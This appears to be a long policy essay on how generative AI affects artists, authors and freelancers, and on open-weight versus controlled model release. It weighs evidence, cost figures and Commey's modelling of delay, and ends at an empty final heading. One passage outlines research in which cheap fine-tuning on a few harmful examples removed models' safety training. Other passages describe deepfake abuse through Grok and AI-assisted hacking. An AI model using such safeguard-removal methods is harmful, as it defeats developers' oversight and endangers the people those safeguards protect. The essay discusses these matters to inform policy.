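Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators posted twice as many works in the first month, and about 25 percent more once the novelty wore off, according to Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). Ratings of their art rose by as much as 50 percent over time. The average work became less novel, but the most novel works became even more novel.

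A follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, suggests that only a few artists account for the new ideas. Zhou, Lee and Gu compared artists who used AI with similar artists who didn't. At first, a small subset of the AI users contributed more novel works because they made many more works overall, but the share of their works that was novel fell.

Books show a similar concentration. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. Of the 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first one, 287 increased their monthly output. The most prolific quarter of them produced 60.5 percent of these later books. One author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's share.

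Experienced authors have an advantage because they already have readers and know what sells. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that authors who were active before ChatGPT have increased their output and still write much of the more popular work.

Some professionals do not feel free to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors in which 45 percent used AI and 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. More than three-quarters of those not using it considered it unethical. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports another survey in which more than half of creative workers used AI, but adoption was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk". An illustrator with many clients can survive a failed experiment or an angry customer more easily than one who needs this month's commission to pay the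 rent.

### What happens when everyone can sell more?

An artist who doubles her output gains less if thousands of others do the same. The best evidence comes from a large stock-image platform, where businesses buy ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the platform began allowing AI images, except for subjects involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the subjects where AI images were allowed with those where they weren't.

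| Outcome per month | Change after AI images were allowed |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% |
| New images | Up 78% |
| Images sold | Up 39% |
| Variety of images | Up 28–35% |
| Sellers who don't use AI | About 23% left |

Buyers gained because they found more images they wanted at the same price. Sellers as a group also sold more, but their number grew faster than sales. If sales rose 39 percent and the number of sellers rose 88 percent, the average seller sold about 26 percent less.

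Sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Goldberg and Lam found signs that the artists who left had been making less appealing work, since the average quality of the remaining artists' new images rose. Non-AI artists did better with pictures of people, perhaps because the platform required a signed release from anyone whose likeness appeared. In the smallest markets, nearly all production shifted to AI.

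Among the novels, books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of titles and 11.3 percent of revenue. They earned about half as much per title as books with no AI text. But there were enough of them that their share of copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. The gap is less alarming than it looks because their sample contains only books published since January 2023. The sample was bound to start with very few titles and fill up with older ones that had stopped selling well.

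A fairer comparison covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. By this measure, books with no AI text released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, which combined fantasy, the supernatural and horror, average revenue rose by 35 percent. AI had arrived latest and spread least in that genre. We would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from human ones, although genres also go in and out of fashion for other reasons.

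Creators can respond to AI by publishing less or by changing subject. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators share their work. Illustrators who drew characters from series popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other illustrators did. Those more exposed to AI also avoided tags that were common on AI images and began to draw characters from a wider range of series.

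Results from China were more encouraging. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a platform where people commission art, before and after an image generator suddenly leaked. Prices fell, but orders rose so much that total revenue grew, and most of the benefit went to artists who were already on the platform. The growth came from private customers who ordered cheap portraits of characters, while commercial orders hardly changed.

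Part of the reason for the difference may be that many of the Chinese customers had probably never commissioned art before, so lower prices brought in new demand. Customers there also still hired an artist, while buyers on the stock-image site could choose a finished AI picture instead of a human one. The Chinese study also covers an early model, and today a private customer could probably make a decent portrait herself.

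### Freelance jobs and prices

On one leading freelance platform, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell 21 percent relative to posts for more manual jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators arrived. Hasan takes both figures from Demirci and colleagues (2025).

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than the rest, and may have been hit hardest. But in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices, according to a study by Teutloff and colleagues described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

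Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, provide more recent data in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). The table shows shares of all Upwork job posts, calculated from their figures.

| Kind of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
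| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

These figures are shares, so a category can gain share while its number of jobs falls. Still, content writers have clearly done worse than video editors. People can get a usable blog post straight from a chatbot, whereas a finished video usually involves footage, sound, editing and several rounds of changes. Video editors' advantage may shrink as video generators improve.

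Jobs that involve AI also pay better, with fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than those of other jobs in the same category and month. But AI-related posts asked for slightly more tasks and for less usual combinations of them, so a freelancer who learns to use AI won't necessarily earn 52 percent more. Both companies also benefit from the message that AI creates work for freelancers.

Hasan's interviews give an idea of how prices fall. One freelancer said his community used to have an unwritten rule that nobody designed a logo for less than five dollars, but now people charged one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then template websites and AI. Another said clients who offered her less money would say, "I can do this with AI, too." That claim can lower an offer even if the client is wrong or hasn't tried AI.

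Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer has a good reason to use AI, but when competitors and clients use it too, the time saved leads to lower prices. His sample is small and mostly students, and no participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

Falling logo prices also make the tools harder for designers to afford. A $20 subscription costs as much as four logos at the old $5 minimum, or 20 logos at $1 each.

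### Have creators' incomes fallen?

Surveys by professional associations suggest that many illustrators have lost work to AI. In a 2026 survey of 549 British illustrators, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose AI, and over half had seen their income fall (Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). *State of Illustration 2025* (The Daily Cartoonist, 2025) reported that income growth was declining in a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide.

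In a survey by the British-based Association of Photographers, 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissions to AI. The share was the same in 2025, but the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). Only about 600 of the association's 3,000 members responded, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to do so.

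Some of the photographers' figures are hard to believe. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) gives a total loss of £1,012 million, but even if all 3,000 members had lost £34,900 each, the total would be about £105 million. The respondents also reported a 10 percent rise in income over the year. The losses and the rise could both be real if other work made up for the lost commissions, or if people estimated what they might have earned without AI.

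National statistics have shown less damage so far. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American artistic occupations with more and less exposure to language models, and finds almost no effect on earnings through 2023. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, concludes from this work that there is little evidence of a broad fall in artists' earnings. But image and video generators were much weaker in 2023 than they are now, and an average over whole occupations can hide large losses among, say, junior illustrators.

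Employment figures since then are mixed. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the United States has lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since ChatGPT's release. AI can't explain all of those losses, since newspapers and film studios were also cutting staff for other reasons. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that job postings for creative professionals rose over six months and describes the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". But Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, and six months is a short period.

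AI has probably taken a good deal of work from illustrators, photographers and writers of routine text, while creative workers as a whole have lost much less. Within each occupation, beginners are at a disadvantage because they used to start out by producing the cheap logos and short articles that AI now produces.

### Open and closed tools in practice

Among image generators, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly are closed, while Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is open-weight.

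| | Closed service | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A free tier or a monthly fee | A graphics card, then only electricity |
| Device | A phone or any laptop | A computer with a good graphics card |
| Control over style | Prompts, sample images and the company's editing tools | All of these, plus further training on one's own pictures |
| Add-ons | Those the company offers | Thousands that other users share for free |
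| Skill | Describing what one wants | Also installing software, combining files and fixing errors |

The closed service is usually cheaper for occasional use. A $400 graphics card costs as much as 50 months of ChatGPT Go, which also makes images. For someone who generates hundreds of pictures a day, the card soon pays for itself.

Video costs far more to generate. In September 2025, Google charged 40 cents per second for its Veo 3 model. A film-maker who needs one minute of video and keeps one clip in five would have to generate 300 seconds, for $120. The smallest version of Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model that Alibaba released the same year, took about four minutes to make a five-second clip on a top gaming graphics card. At that rate, it could generate 300 seconds in about four hours for the price of the electricity, but the video would have a smaller picture and no sound. The card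 alone cost around $1,600 when it came out.

Open-weight models give professionals more control. The most popular kind of add-on, called a LoRA, is a small file that changes the images the model produces without altering the original weights. An illustrator can train one on a few dozen of her own drawings so that a character looks the same on every page of a children's book. Other add-ons set a figure's pose or the layout of a scene. She can also keep the same version of the model until the book is finished.

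Reliable figures on who uses each kind are scarce. Hasan's interviewees named tools including ChatGPT, Gemini, Canva and AI photo editors, which people mostly use as hosted services. This fits the costs in the table. People with little money or technical skill tend to get more from a cheap closed service, while open-weight models mainly suit hobbyists with gaming computers, technically skilled artists and small studios. People who pay a website to host the model and its add-ons don't need a graphics card, but they still need some of the skill.

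### Who should be paid for the training data?

Developers trained image and language models on huge numbers of pictures and books, mostly without asking the people who made them. One side of the dispute argues that free and cheap tools return the value of that work to everyone. Readers and buyers seem to have gained. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from the book market by 7 percent in 2025. In January 2026, they had estimated a possible long-run gain of 25 to 50 percent, so such estimates depend heavily on the method.

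Critics argue that generative AI tools move income from creators to developers and users. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* covers a report by British creators' organisations, which accuse AI companies of taking creators' work without permission and then making them compete with what the tools produce.

Both sides can be right, because millions of readers may each gain a little from a wider choice of novels while a few thousand novelists lose much of their income. Free access to generative AI doesn't necessarily make up for a novelist's loss, because her competitors have it too.

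Training a model on a writer's own books can help it compete with that writer. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7 percent of the time. After the researchers trained models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62 percent of the time. Judges without literary training preferred AI in both cases. Passages of this length are much easier to sustain than a novel, though.

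US law hasn't settled who is right. Courts have to decide whether training is "fair use", which allows some copying without permission, and one factor is the effect on the market for the original work. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) summarises the main cases:

- In June 2025, two California judges ruled for AI companies, Anthropic in one case and Meta in the other. The judge in Meta's case said that such copying would often be illegal.
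- Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.
- In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use right to train a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria thought a flood of competing AI books could decide the question, but the authors had given him no evidence of one. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their findings as evidence on this point. Goldberg and Lam similarly conclude that AI images compete with human ones, which may support some payment to the owners of training material. According to Stanford GSB, they don't think their results justify a ban.

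Anthropic's settlement covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each before legal fees. To qualify, a book needed a timely US copyright registration. Reimers and Waldfogel note that authors without a traditional publisher often don't register their work, so many self-published authors would have received nothing. The same condition excluded many books from other countries.

Open release makes it harder to pay creators. A company that hosts a model can count what its customers generate and pay creators a share, much as the stock-image platform pays sellers a third of the price of each licence. Nobody counts the pictures people make on their own computers, and a developer that gives its model away may have no income to share. The developer could still pay creators once, before training, and creators can still sue it, as they sued Meta over its open-weight models in the California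 case.

An artist's work is harder to remove from a model once its weights have been released. If an artist objects, a hosted service can block requests for her style or replace the model. Stability AI let artists withdraw their images before it trained Stable Diffusion 3, but people could keep using the earlier versions. Anyone who has the weights can also use an artist's drawings to train an add-on that imitates her style. Being able to modify a model this freely also lets people make sexual deepfakes.

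Publishing the training data, unlike publishing only the weights, helps creators because it lets them find out whether a developer used their work. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images from a public index that artists could search. Most open-weight developers don't publish such a list, so creators lose control of their work without learning what the developer took.

### Smaller languages and traditions

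AI can also change what people write. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) in which Indians and Americans wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions saved the Americans more effort and pushed the Indians towards Western styles. An Indian writer could therefore finish a story faster with AI, but it might sound less like her own.

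A local group could adapt an open-weight model to its own literature or art, but the adapted model may still not reflect the group's culture well. Agarwal and colleagues found that models developed for Indian languages reflected Indian values no better than global models did. The group would need plenty of good local material and the consent of the people who made it.

The stock-image results also suggest a danger for small traditions. AI increased variety and sales most in niche markets, the same markets where production shifted almost entirely to AI. If a regional style of textile design has only a few dozen living practitioners, an outsider with an add-on trained on photographs of their work could produce more designs in a week than they make in a year. This might introduce the style to new buyers, but the practitioners would earn something only if those buyers could tell which designs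 were the practitioners' own and cared about the difference.

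## When does open release serve more people than controlled access?

An illustrator can download an image model and train it on her own drawings, but a teenager can use the same model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The classmate gains nothing from the release and may never have used AI. Whether publishing a model serves more people than keeping it behind a controlled service therefore depends on how many people can use it, who gets hurt, and whether control would have protected those people.

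### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026, after US officials floated a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia organized an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft and others, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small firms and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to lower prices and spread the gains. They also want customers to be able to leave a provider, and defenders to have models as capable as those attackers use.

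The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but they don't accept that closed models are safe by default. Thieves can break into a closed model's servers, and the model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few models, one failure affects many people.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and cheap models give customers a reason to buy more of both. The letter includes no estimate of how much any group gains, and it concerns American hospitals, farms and classrooms rather than poor countries.

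In an interview with Stanford HAI, James Landay of Stanford argues that when a few firms control the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models carry. Users also find it harder to leave over time, because the service accumulates their history. Landay thinks open weights, which he calls "open distribution", solve only part of this. He wants developers to publish their code and either the training data or a thorough account of it, and universities to build leading systems themselves.

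AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. It also points out that the same rule can burden open developers more than closed ones. Under a law that makes developers liable for misuse, for example, a company that hosts its model can monitor and suspend customers, but one that has published its weights can't. The essay's claim that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage is now less convincing, since it came out months before Mythos Preview.

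*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the most direct argument for open release in poorer countries. It cites 2024 research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. Universities elsewhere can still run small downloaded models on ordinary servers. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to foreign services and informal channels, which would leave them more dependent and harder to oversee.

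His evidence is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69 percent of organisations in a survey of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Both cases show that people get around restrictions, but neither involved a restriction on open weights, and we can't tell from them whether the restrictions did more harm than good.

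### The case for keeping control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the other side in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and opposes banning US businesses from using Chinese ones, partly because a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to stop criminals. But he worries about more capable models, because developers can't monitor how people use published weights or withdraw them, and can't easily make safeguards last.

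Removing a model's safeguards can be very cheap. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training by spending less than 20 cents to fine-tune it on ten harmful examples. They did this to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hosted models therefore have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them, though the host can screen the training examples and close the customer's account.

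Most people would not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can do so and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. A charity that adapts a model to a local language should therefore test its safety again, which takes skill and money that small charities may lack.

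Developers can make misuse harder by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. But filtering the data may remove useful knowledge, and users can still give the model dangerous information.

Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition, but he disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

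Anthropic has an interest in this too. It has not released any open-weight models, and it did not sign the letter even after OpenAI and Google had (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Amodei rejects the accusation that Anthropic wants to protect its closed models from competition (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced models from sophisticated attackers.

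The two sides are closer on testing than their dispute suggests, since AI Frontiers also accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release. But the same test could still treat open and closed models differently. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what an attacker could do with it after removing its safeguards, and most current safeguards can be removed. An open model could then fail where an equally capable closed model passes, and people would lose the model they could download while companies kept selling the hosted one. That may be right for a very dangerous model, but it makes the rules for failing a test as important as the test itself.

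### Would smaller profits slow progress for everyone?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains the reasoning. Good free models force closed developers to charge less, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also provide less money because they expect lower future profits. Lambert agrees that open models slow development but welcomes this, because businesses adopt cheaper AI more widely and society gets more time to prepare for new capabilities.

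The slowdown could eventually hurt people who never buy a frontier model, since today's frontier abilities tend to reach cheap models later. Suppose competition from open weights made progress 10 percent slower. After five years, the frontier would be about six months behind where it could have been, and a user of an open-weight model that trails the frontier by three months would be about nine months behind that point. She would still be better off if, without open weights, she would have had to wait more than nine months for a model she could afford. But the delay would grow for as long as the slowdown lasted.

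Neither Ball nor Lambert estimates the effect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's claim and argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access after it publishes its weights. That helps explain how an open developer survives, but it doesn't show whether closed developers will invest less.

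Ball also warns of "full AI communism", in which the state ends up providing AI as public infrastructure. People who can't afford $20 a month for AI may find this less alarming than he does, though a state that runs everyone's AI could also use it to watch or censor them.

### Keeping open models a few months behind

Lambert takes a middle position. He thinks even publishing Claude Mythos would have done relatively little damage in July 2026, but he expects far more dangerous models to follow. He therefore wants the best models to spend several months under controlled access before similar ones become downloadable, and calls this delay a "natural buffer".

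In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5. It also trained versions of gpt-oss on harmful material to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, turn the idea into a procedure. Models well below the frontier need only simple evaluations. Models level with the best closed ones need standard tests, and models that surpass them need the most intensive tests and an outside audit. Developers then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. They can publish a green model, must release a yellow one in stages or restrict access to it, and must hold back a red one.

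Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to other users through hosted access, and finally as published weights. This account comes from Z.ai itself, but the example shows that an open-weight developer can give defenders a head start without keeping the model closed permanently.

Delaying open release by a few months does little harm to many poorer users, unless they compete with people who have the newest models. If a model is dangerous, the delay gives people time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger. How well they can use that time depends on where they live.

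Tse and colleagues judge whether a risk is acceptable partly by how well a society can resist and recover from attacks. But published weights reach every country at once, so a release could be acceptable for a country with well-staffed hospitals and good cyber defences but too risky for one without them. A poorer country may need the free model more and also be less able to cope with its misuse.

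### Who gets hurt?

Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic and that the vast majority of "nudify" apps, which make clothed people look naked, explicitly target women. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Schools have reported students using these apps on classmates, mostly girls, and abusive partners also use such images.

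It's much less clear who loses most to AI-assisted fraud. Criminals have used cloned voices and faked videos to trick executives into transferring millions, and have impersonated relatives to take smaller sums from ordinary people. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues found no systematic data on how common or severe such crimes are, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them. Without better data, we can't tell whether poorer or older people lose more than others. Even if a company loses far more money, a small theft can do greater damage to someone without savings.

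Victims of AI-assisted hacking are just as hard to count. Open weights make some attacks cheaper to attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. These estimates use list prices for the models and exclude the attacker's labour. Lower costs also let small defenders run more tests, but testing protects people only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Clinics and local governments without technical staff will probably take longest to fix them.

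### Grok was a closed service

Controlled access can also fail to protect people. xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X, and in late 2025 users could ask it to alter photos of real people. According to Holyrood, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, or around 190 a minute. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

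Women were again the main targets. Computer Weekly describes an AI Forensics study of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Just over half of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people presented as women.

On January 9, X limited image generation to paying users. This may have reduced the number of images, but people could still abuse others by paying for a subscription. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. X then restricted image editing for paying users as well, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

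The developer of a downloadable model could not have done that. But X's control helped only once the company chose to use it, after the images had spread. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and an EU ban on nudification tools took effect only in December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

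Grok also made abuse unusually easy. Users needed no graphics card, software or skill, and Grok posted the results on a network with a huge audience. An open-weight model doesn't have these features by itself, but someone can build it into an app that does. Stopping the app may require action by app stores, payment companies and the police.

### What does one more release add?

By January 2025, experts broadly agreed on judging open models by their marginal risk, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is possible with existing tools. If criminals commit 100 successful frauds a month with existing tools and would commit 104 after a release, the marginal risk is four frauds a month, even if they use the new model for all 104.

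Comparing a new model with existing tools stops people from blaming it for everything its users do, but it can also hide a growing problem. If ten releases in a row each raise fraud by 4 percent, fraud ends up 48 percent higher (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48). Each release looks minor because the existing tools it is compared with include the earlier releases. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, and Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the total has become too large.

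A reviewer also has to ask how easy the existing tools are to use. Software for making fake nudes existed before Grok's image editing, so a reviewer who considered only what was technically possible might have expected little extra harm. Özcan and colleagues make the related point that open-weight models differ too much in ability for one judgment to cover them all.

The benefits of a release also depend on what people can already use. If a clinic can already download a model that translates its leaflets well, another equally good one adds almost nothing. The first decent model in a language that existing models handle poorly could add a great deal, even if it's much less capable than the best models.

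### Commey's model of delay

Restricting a model delays only people who can't get something similar another way. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes this mathematically. Capable attackers, such as states and organised criminals, may steal a model, distil one from its answers or use a foreign release. Defenders usually have fewer options and have to stay within the law. Casual misusers probably won't get the ability at all unless someone makes it easy to get.

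Commey assumes that attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. That means an average wait of about 12.6 months for attackers and 17 months for defenders. The chance that someone is still waiting after a given time shrinks exponentially, and immediate release benefits only those who would still be waiting:

added use = usefulness × e^(−rate × years)

Here *e* is about 2.718. If the model is equally useful to everyone, with a usefulness of 1, release adds this much use compared with restriction:

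| Time after release | Capable attackers | Defenders | Casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, 61 percent of attackers would have found a substitute anyway, compared with 50 percent of defenders, so release helps defenders more. Defenders still gain more in Commey's baseline (0.47, compared with 0.43 for attackers), even though the model there is somewhat more useful to attackers.

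The result depends on attackers having better alternatives than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. Release then adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders. He chose all these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Even when defenders gain more use than attackers, release can do more harm than good, because the small amounts of damage done by many casual misusers can add up. Suppose, using invented weights, that each unit of use lets defenders prevent 3 units of harm, capable attackers cause 2, and casual misusers cause 0.5. After a year, defenders prevent about 1.5 units of harm, and the other two groups together cause about 1.3. If casual misusers cause 1 unit of harm per unit of use instead of 0.5, the total harm rises to about 1.8 and release makes things worse.

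### How much can a head start achieve?

A developer can also give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. This protects people only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the chance as follows:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

Here *d* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *a* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *w* is the length of the early window in years. If defenders take six months on average, *d* is 2 per year. If *a* is 0.95 per year and the window is three months, the chance is 2 ÷ 2.95 × (1 − e^(−0.74)), or about 35 percent.

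The table applies the formula to faster and slower defenders.

| Average time to put protection in place | Three-month window | Twelve-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 93% |
| 6 months | 35% | 64% |
| 12 months | 20% | 44% |

Defenders who need six months benefit more from working faster than from a longer window. Cutting their average time to one month raises the chance from 35 to 89 percent, while quadrupling the window raises it only to 64 percent. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take a little under five months, which gives a chance of about 42 percent with a three-month window.

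A large software company may belong in the first row and a small hospital in the last. The company's head start may not help a hospital that runs its own old system.

### Which policy comes out best?

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. At his baseline values, early access for defenders does best, followed closely by immediate open release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third, and open release with minimal restrictions comes last. The best length for the early-access period is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating that as a recommendation because he capped the period at two years.

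He then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions and repeats the exercise with wider and narrower ranges. The table shows how often each policy wins.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

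In the narrow ranges, controlled access wins in only 7.7 percent of combinations. How often it wins therefore depends heavily on which assumptions seem reasonable. Commey did not estimate how likely each combination is, so the percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

The ranking depends more on the harm from casual misuse and the benefits of wider access than on how fast attackers are. Within the main ranges, controlled access wins 2.5 percent of cases in the quarter where casual misuse does least harm and 38.2 percent in the quarter where it does most. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the benefits of wider access go from the lowest quarter to the highest, and from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as attackers go from slowest to fastest.

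Safeguards matter too, even though capable attackers can remove them, because some casual misusers can't or won't remove them and are stopped. This is why open release with safeguards wins so much more often than open release with minimal restrictions.

### Where poorer users fit in

Commey's model has no separate group for people with little money. It combines privacy, competition, local control and other benefits into one figure for each policy. He assumes this figure is higher for open release than for controlled access, so we can't use the model to learn whether open release benefits ordinary people more. The model also gives a dollar's worth of benefit the same weight whether it goes to a bank or a village clinic.

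Harm is also counted as a single total, so a policy could come out best because millions of people get slightly cheaper software, even if a smaller number of women and girls suffer severe abuse. We can't tell from the total whether that trade is morally acceptable.

The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Commey acknowledges that hardware, expertise and language can preserve inequality, and he tests what happens when some groups need longer to start using a released model. In that test, immediate release with safeguards beats early access for defenders only if defenders start using the model before capable attackers do. A poor country's defenders may well be slower than those attackers, so they could do better with early access, as long as the developer includes them and helps them use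 the model.

Hardware costs also keep out casual misusers, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers. A company that hosts such a model can offer it to a school at a low price and still monitor requests and close accounts. Responsible hosts therefore keep some of the protection of controlled access for most users, but not against someone who can afford the machines to run the model independently.

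### Different models, different answers

A small model for translation or tutoring is a good candidate for open release. Many people who can't pay for a subscription could use it through a local school or charity, and it adds little to what attackers can already do. It would still help some scammers write better messages, especially in a language that earlier models handled badly.

The argument that defenders need open models is weaker for image models. A security team can use a hacking model to find and fix its own flaws, but a woman can't protect herself from fake nudes by downloading the software that makes them. The benefits go to other people, such as illustrators and small studios. The developer can reduce the conflict between these groups by removing sexual content from the training data before release. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an increasingly effective way to make such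 abuse harder.

Whether open release of a model that is good at hacking serves more people depends on what attackers already have. If similar models are available elsewhere, keeping this one closed mostly hurts defenders who can't get through the vetting. If it is well ahead of everything else, a short period of early access makes sense, and it should include the people who maintain neglected systems as well as large companies.

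The best reason to delay open release is the risk of biological misuse. If tests suggest that a model could help a small group start a pandemic, giving defenders a short head start before release would achieve little. Poor countries waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines, so they could bear much of the harm from a release meant to include them.

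## What else could widen access?

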